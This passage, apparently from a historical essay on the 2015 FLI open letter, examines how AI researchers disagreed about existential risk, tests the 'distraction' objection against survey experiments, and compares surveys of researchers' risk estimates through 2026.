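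Bengio and LeCun have since drawn different conclusions. Fortune (2023) reported that by May 2023 Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow deep learning pioneer, who had just left Google to speak more freely. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Bengio said he realized in 2023 that AI was on a course that could be very dangerous, and changed his work as a result.

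LeCun still thinks the risks are overstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into separate premises. One is that developers will build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go, as engineers made turbojets safe over decades of adjustment without a general theory of safety. Another is that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. The first premise assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, and the second assumes that the good systems will be at least as capable as the bad ones.

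### Jobs, privacy and the distraction objection

Ng told Splinter that the bigger worry was jobs, because smarter machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, cited the risk of trading algorithms crashing the economy and power grids shutting down after overreacting to fluctuations. He said in the statement that Sherman reprinted that such worries "should play a central role" in developing AI. Selman gave the example of a mortgage company whose software digs so deeply into an applicant's data that it breaks the law. Bengio was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

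These are claims about which problems matter most. The distraction objection also assumes that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and that long-term risk takes some of the share that near-term harms would otherwise get. This is plausible, since a story about extinction is more exciting than one about mortgage software, and politicians read headlines. Critics add that the subject suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical machine than the harm their products do now. Believers in long-term risk also accuse their opponents of self-interest. Yampolskiy compares industry sceptics to tobacco companies because their income depends on unrestricted AI development.

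There was little sign of such a trade-off in January 2015. The priorities document gave more space to short-term questions, and many of the news reports mentioned near-term topics. Nobody can say what Musk would otherwise have done with his $10 million. But the headlines and pictures, which are all many readers see, focused on long-term risk.

The objection returned after the release of ChatGPT, by which time it could be tested by experiment. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates extreme risks, discusses the editorial.

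### Testing for distraction with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on a different topic: the catastrophic risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

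Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered the ratings for those harms. Their effects on those ratings follow, with P values adjusted for multiple tests (values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant).

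| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. It is the largest in the table and falls just short of statistical significance, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make individuals forget about bias or lost jobs.

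The distraction objection is mostly about how foundations divide limited money and how editors divide limited space. Hoes and Gilardi did not study research funding, lawmaking or editors' choices, and they did not follow readers through months of coverage. They based their test of distraction on ratings, which allowed participants to rate both long-term and present risks highly. Rankings would come closer to a real choice, but they collected those only in the first two studies and did not use them for the test. Hoes put the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

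### The objection in 2026

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a current version of the case in the journal AI and Ethics. They describe critics who say that debate about uncontrollable AI takes up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that people could better use elsewhere. The neglected problems they list have less to do with faulty software than Ng's or Selman's did, and more to do with power: the dominance of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

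Bareis and two colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and, after screening, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support. Many papers described AI in human terms, and some of these defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness. Few considered politics or corporate power. The researchers conclude that such speculation is "detrimental to the current regulatory need to tackle AI harms" and want attention to shift to how society uses AI now.

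Their criticism of the papers is useful and echoes what LeCun and Etzioni said about confusing intelligence with a will. But they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so a sample of journal articles may miss both the best and worst arguments.

The evidence that near-term harms lost regulation is weaker. Bareis and colleagues point out that the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction in 2023, that Bengio chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that a Californian bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. But California's governor rejected the bill, and the EU's AI Act, which the code supplements, also has rules on AI in hiring and policing. These cases show that long-term risk has gained political attention, but showing that it displaced near-term harms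 would require identifying laws or grants that legislators and funders gave up as a result.

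## The organizers' claim to speak for mainstream AI research

LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, George and Selman all signed the open letter, although they doubted that superintelligence was a pressing danger. Their names helped FLI present the letter as the view of leading AI researchers. But its four mild paragraphs contained almost nothing about danger, so their signatures are poor evidence of what they thought about that danger.

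### How FLI presented the letter

Galef's announcement for FLI was headlined "AI Leaders Sign Open Letter" and began "Top AI researchers from industry and academia". The list of signatories gave the same impression. It starts with Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, followed by Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president. Selman is next, then Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, which runs another of the field's main conferences. Nearly all of the first 35 signatories worked in AI. Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th, Hawking 46th and Yudkowsky 48th. Tegmark is about 100th in the version AI Magazine printed.

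The magazine's editor wrote in a note to the Future of Life Institute letter that the earliest names appeared "in order and as they signed". That is hard to believe, because the three founders of DeepMind are listed together, as are the two founders of Vicarious, and five MIRI researchers appear in a row. Somebody probably sorted the first few dozen names by field and employer, with the AI researchers at the top. The names and job titles were real, so this was ordinary publicity, but a reporter looking for Musk or Hawking had to read past about three dozen AI researchers first.

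On 11 January, CSER put the number of signatories at "over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers". By the winter there were nearly 7,000. The Future of Life Institute's web page now gives "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on a counter, probably because the text is older. AI Magazine's editor noted that the signatories included students, filmmakers, health-care professionals and journalists. One of the journalists was George Dvorsky of io9, the Gizmodo section that had covered the letter. The later signatures therefore measure public support, and only the early ones are much use as evidence of AI researchers' views. Even the early signatories were not a representative sample, because many had attended the conference and several worked for institutes that study long-term risk.

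In his February article, Ó hÉigeartaigh put near-term questions first: automated jobs, blame for self-driving car accidents, autonomous weapons, and the role of algorithms in the 2010 "flash crash" on the financial markets. He discussed human-level AI near the end, as a potentially very risky invention. He argued that learning to understand and control today's systems was also preparation for later ones, since we "can't assume we'll get it right by default." If he was right, people who disagreed about superintelligence could still support the same research.

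FLI was more direct on a later page about the benefits and risks of AI, which the news agency Pressenza reposted. FLI wrote that Hawking, Musk and others had expressed concern about the risks of AI in the media and in open letters, "joined by many leading AI researchers". That is closer to the newspapers' version of events than to Galef's announcement. FLI also gave a date for the forecast that Tegmark had reported from the conference, writing that most of the AI researchers there had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

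On the same page, FLI tried to correct the popular idea of evil robots. It wrote that the concern "isn't malevolence but competence" and gave the example of an obedient car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and delivers its passenger "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Supporters of the letter had little control over the images used in coverage. Even Walsh's article in favour of the letter appeared on Phys.org with a photograph of a Terminator painted on a brick wall.

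### What the signatories agreed on

The letter's "broad consensus" is that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow. The signatories added that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely. People could sign that whether they expected superintelligence within twenty years or never, which is how LeCun and Etzioni came to sign alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

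Some signatories read more into the letter than others. Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in Slate that it made three claims. The first was that AI research seeks to build systems that act "at (or above) human level", though the letter does not mention human level.

The people closest to the letter also described its purpose in different ways. Selman, a contributor, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise near-term concerns. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". When Musk announced his gift four days after the letter's release, he talked about negative outcomes that were "quite severe".

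Selman's account fits the text best, but his use of "us" is doubtful. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder who signed, had written in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and Russell had written of "perhaps even species-ending problems". Both were as much a part of AI research as Selman. The letter was compatible with their worry and with his lack of it, and neither side could fairly claim to speak for all the signatories.

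### Dietterich and Horvitz

The second and third signatories, Dietterich and Horvitz, soon had trouble with the press too. On 26 January, they set out their views in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. Two days later, Prowse (2015) tweeted a BBC News headline about Horvitz, "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief".

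A writer on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about advanced AI, then posted an attack on the statement, quoting its remark that doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". The quotation stopped in the middle of a paragraph. Dietterich and Horvitz had gone straight on to say that a great deal of work remained on three risks:

- programming errors
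- cyberattacks
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out an order literally and does harm (their example was a self-driving car told to hurry to the airport)

They asked governments and philanthropists to pay for this work, and wrote that AI must not control dangerous systems until people were highly confident that it would behave safely.

A commenter who knew both men's views objected that paragraphs had been cut and asked for a new title. The writer added the paragraphs and renamed the post *(misleading title removed)*, which is still its title. Another commenter pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were near the top of FLI's own list.

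The writer had a point about the substance. Dietterich and Horvitz said the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem was not new and that AI systems should work out what people really mean, but nobody in 2015 could build a system that did this reliably. Dietterich and Horvitz also did not discuss whether the problem becomes harder when the machine is more intelligent than the people instructing it, which is Russell and Bostrom's main worry.

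Dietterich repeated both parts of his view in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015). He called machines that try to exterminate people more science fiction than fact, but he welcomed Musk's gift and said the risks of AI were getting "long-overdue attention". In an essay for the website Edge, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), he made fun of the idea that AI researchers handle a substance called "Smartonium" that blows up if too much of it is in one place.

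Dietterich and Horvitz published the fuller version of the January statement, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), that October in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. They dropped the science-fiction sentence and wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning, though a system that redesigns itself might still make significant jumps in ability. They also warned that a system in charge of financial markets or weapons could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

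They put near-term risks first and added two to January's list: the difficulty of transferring control between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. But they also wrote that computer scientists must investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even if they thought the risk very small and far off. They asked for "deeper study" of superintelligence and, if it turned out to be a significant risk, for safety practices to neutralize it. This position is very close to the open letter's, and a headline about whether AI will kill us can't convey it.

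### Counting opinions

In May 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Marginal Revolution's collection of sceptics with a list of twelve AI researchers who were concerned about the technology. He included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or an approaching "singularity", the point at which machines advance beyond human control or understanding. Ten were alive, including Russell, Legg, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The other two were the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

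The list disproves the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. It can't show how many were, because Alexander chose the names for their opinions, and some of the twelve were not very worried. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, looked forward to machines becoming humanity's heirs. David McAllester thought the early stages of general AI would be safe and would give people time to prepare for the later ones.

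Alexander took his figures from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), a survey by Müller and Bostrom, who both signed the open letter. The 550 people they asked included members of the Greek AI association, people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. On average, those who replied put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%.

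Etzioni distrusted that survey and ran his own. In March 2016, AAAI sent one question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for their long records in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

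Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether they were worried. He had counted everyone who answered "more than 25 years" as unworried, including Russell. By that logic, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should also ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away.

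Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's figures. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to him gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. This is better evidence because Bostrom did ask about harm, but the figure combines moderately bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it does not show how many feared extinction. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

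The later surveys are much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded in late 2023, a response rate of 15%. They asked each person one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

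| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. However, 68% thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to have a good overall outcome than a bad one. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is roughly what the open letter had asked for.

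The percentages are not very reliable. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, which is impossible because the first risk is part of the second. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of this risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was worded. The respondents' forecast for mathematics also proved far too slow. They gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems like the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, took three years. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that Alpöge had found with Claude.

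Dietterich was invited to take part but refused. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some made people assume human-level AI would be built. The question on overall effects does contain that assumption, but the three in the table do not. His doubt that people filling in a survey perform a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, because nobody had asked them to justify their numbers.

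Katja Grace, who leads the survey and had signed the 2015 letter as a MIRI researcher, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so worried people had little reason to be more likely to answer. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, which makes it unlikely that a small group of committed believers produced the result.

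In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey, but the replies they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately although it overlaps with long-term risk. In a separate question, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

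The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about fake news, which is already here, and the spread of false information was also the scenario that the largest share of respondents in Grace's survey found concerning (86%). Sofge wrote in 2015 that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". That was still true in 2024 if it refers to people who worry about superintelligence more than anything else, but if it includes everyone who takes the possibility seriously, it was false by 2023, and Bostrom's figures suggest that it was doubtful even in 2015.

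### Where the signatories stood later

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Signing it meant taking a position on extinction, so it is far better evidence of their views than the 2015 letter. Other well-known researchers published a rebuttal soon afterwards. LeCun, who is listed just above Hinton and Bengio on the 2015 letter, still thinks such fears are overstated.

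The first three signatories also came to hold different views. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argued directly against the sceptics and acknowledged in the title that there were many of them. Dietterich's refusal of the survey shows that he still wanted each risk studied separately and disliked the emphasis on extinction. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, wrote that the abilities of neural networks were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles", and that AI's rapid spread had deepened his sense of responsibility.

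FLI's own position changed the most. On the page that Pressenza reposted, it had written that the best way to keep AI beneficial was to speed up safety research rather than impede the technology. In 2025 it published a Statement on Superintelligence, now with 134,015 signatures, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely.
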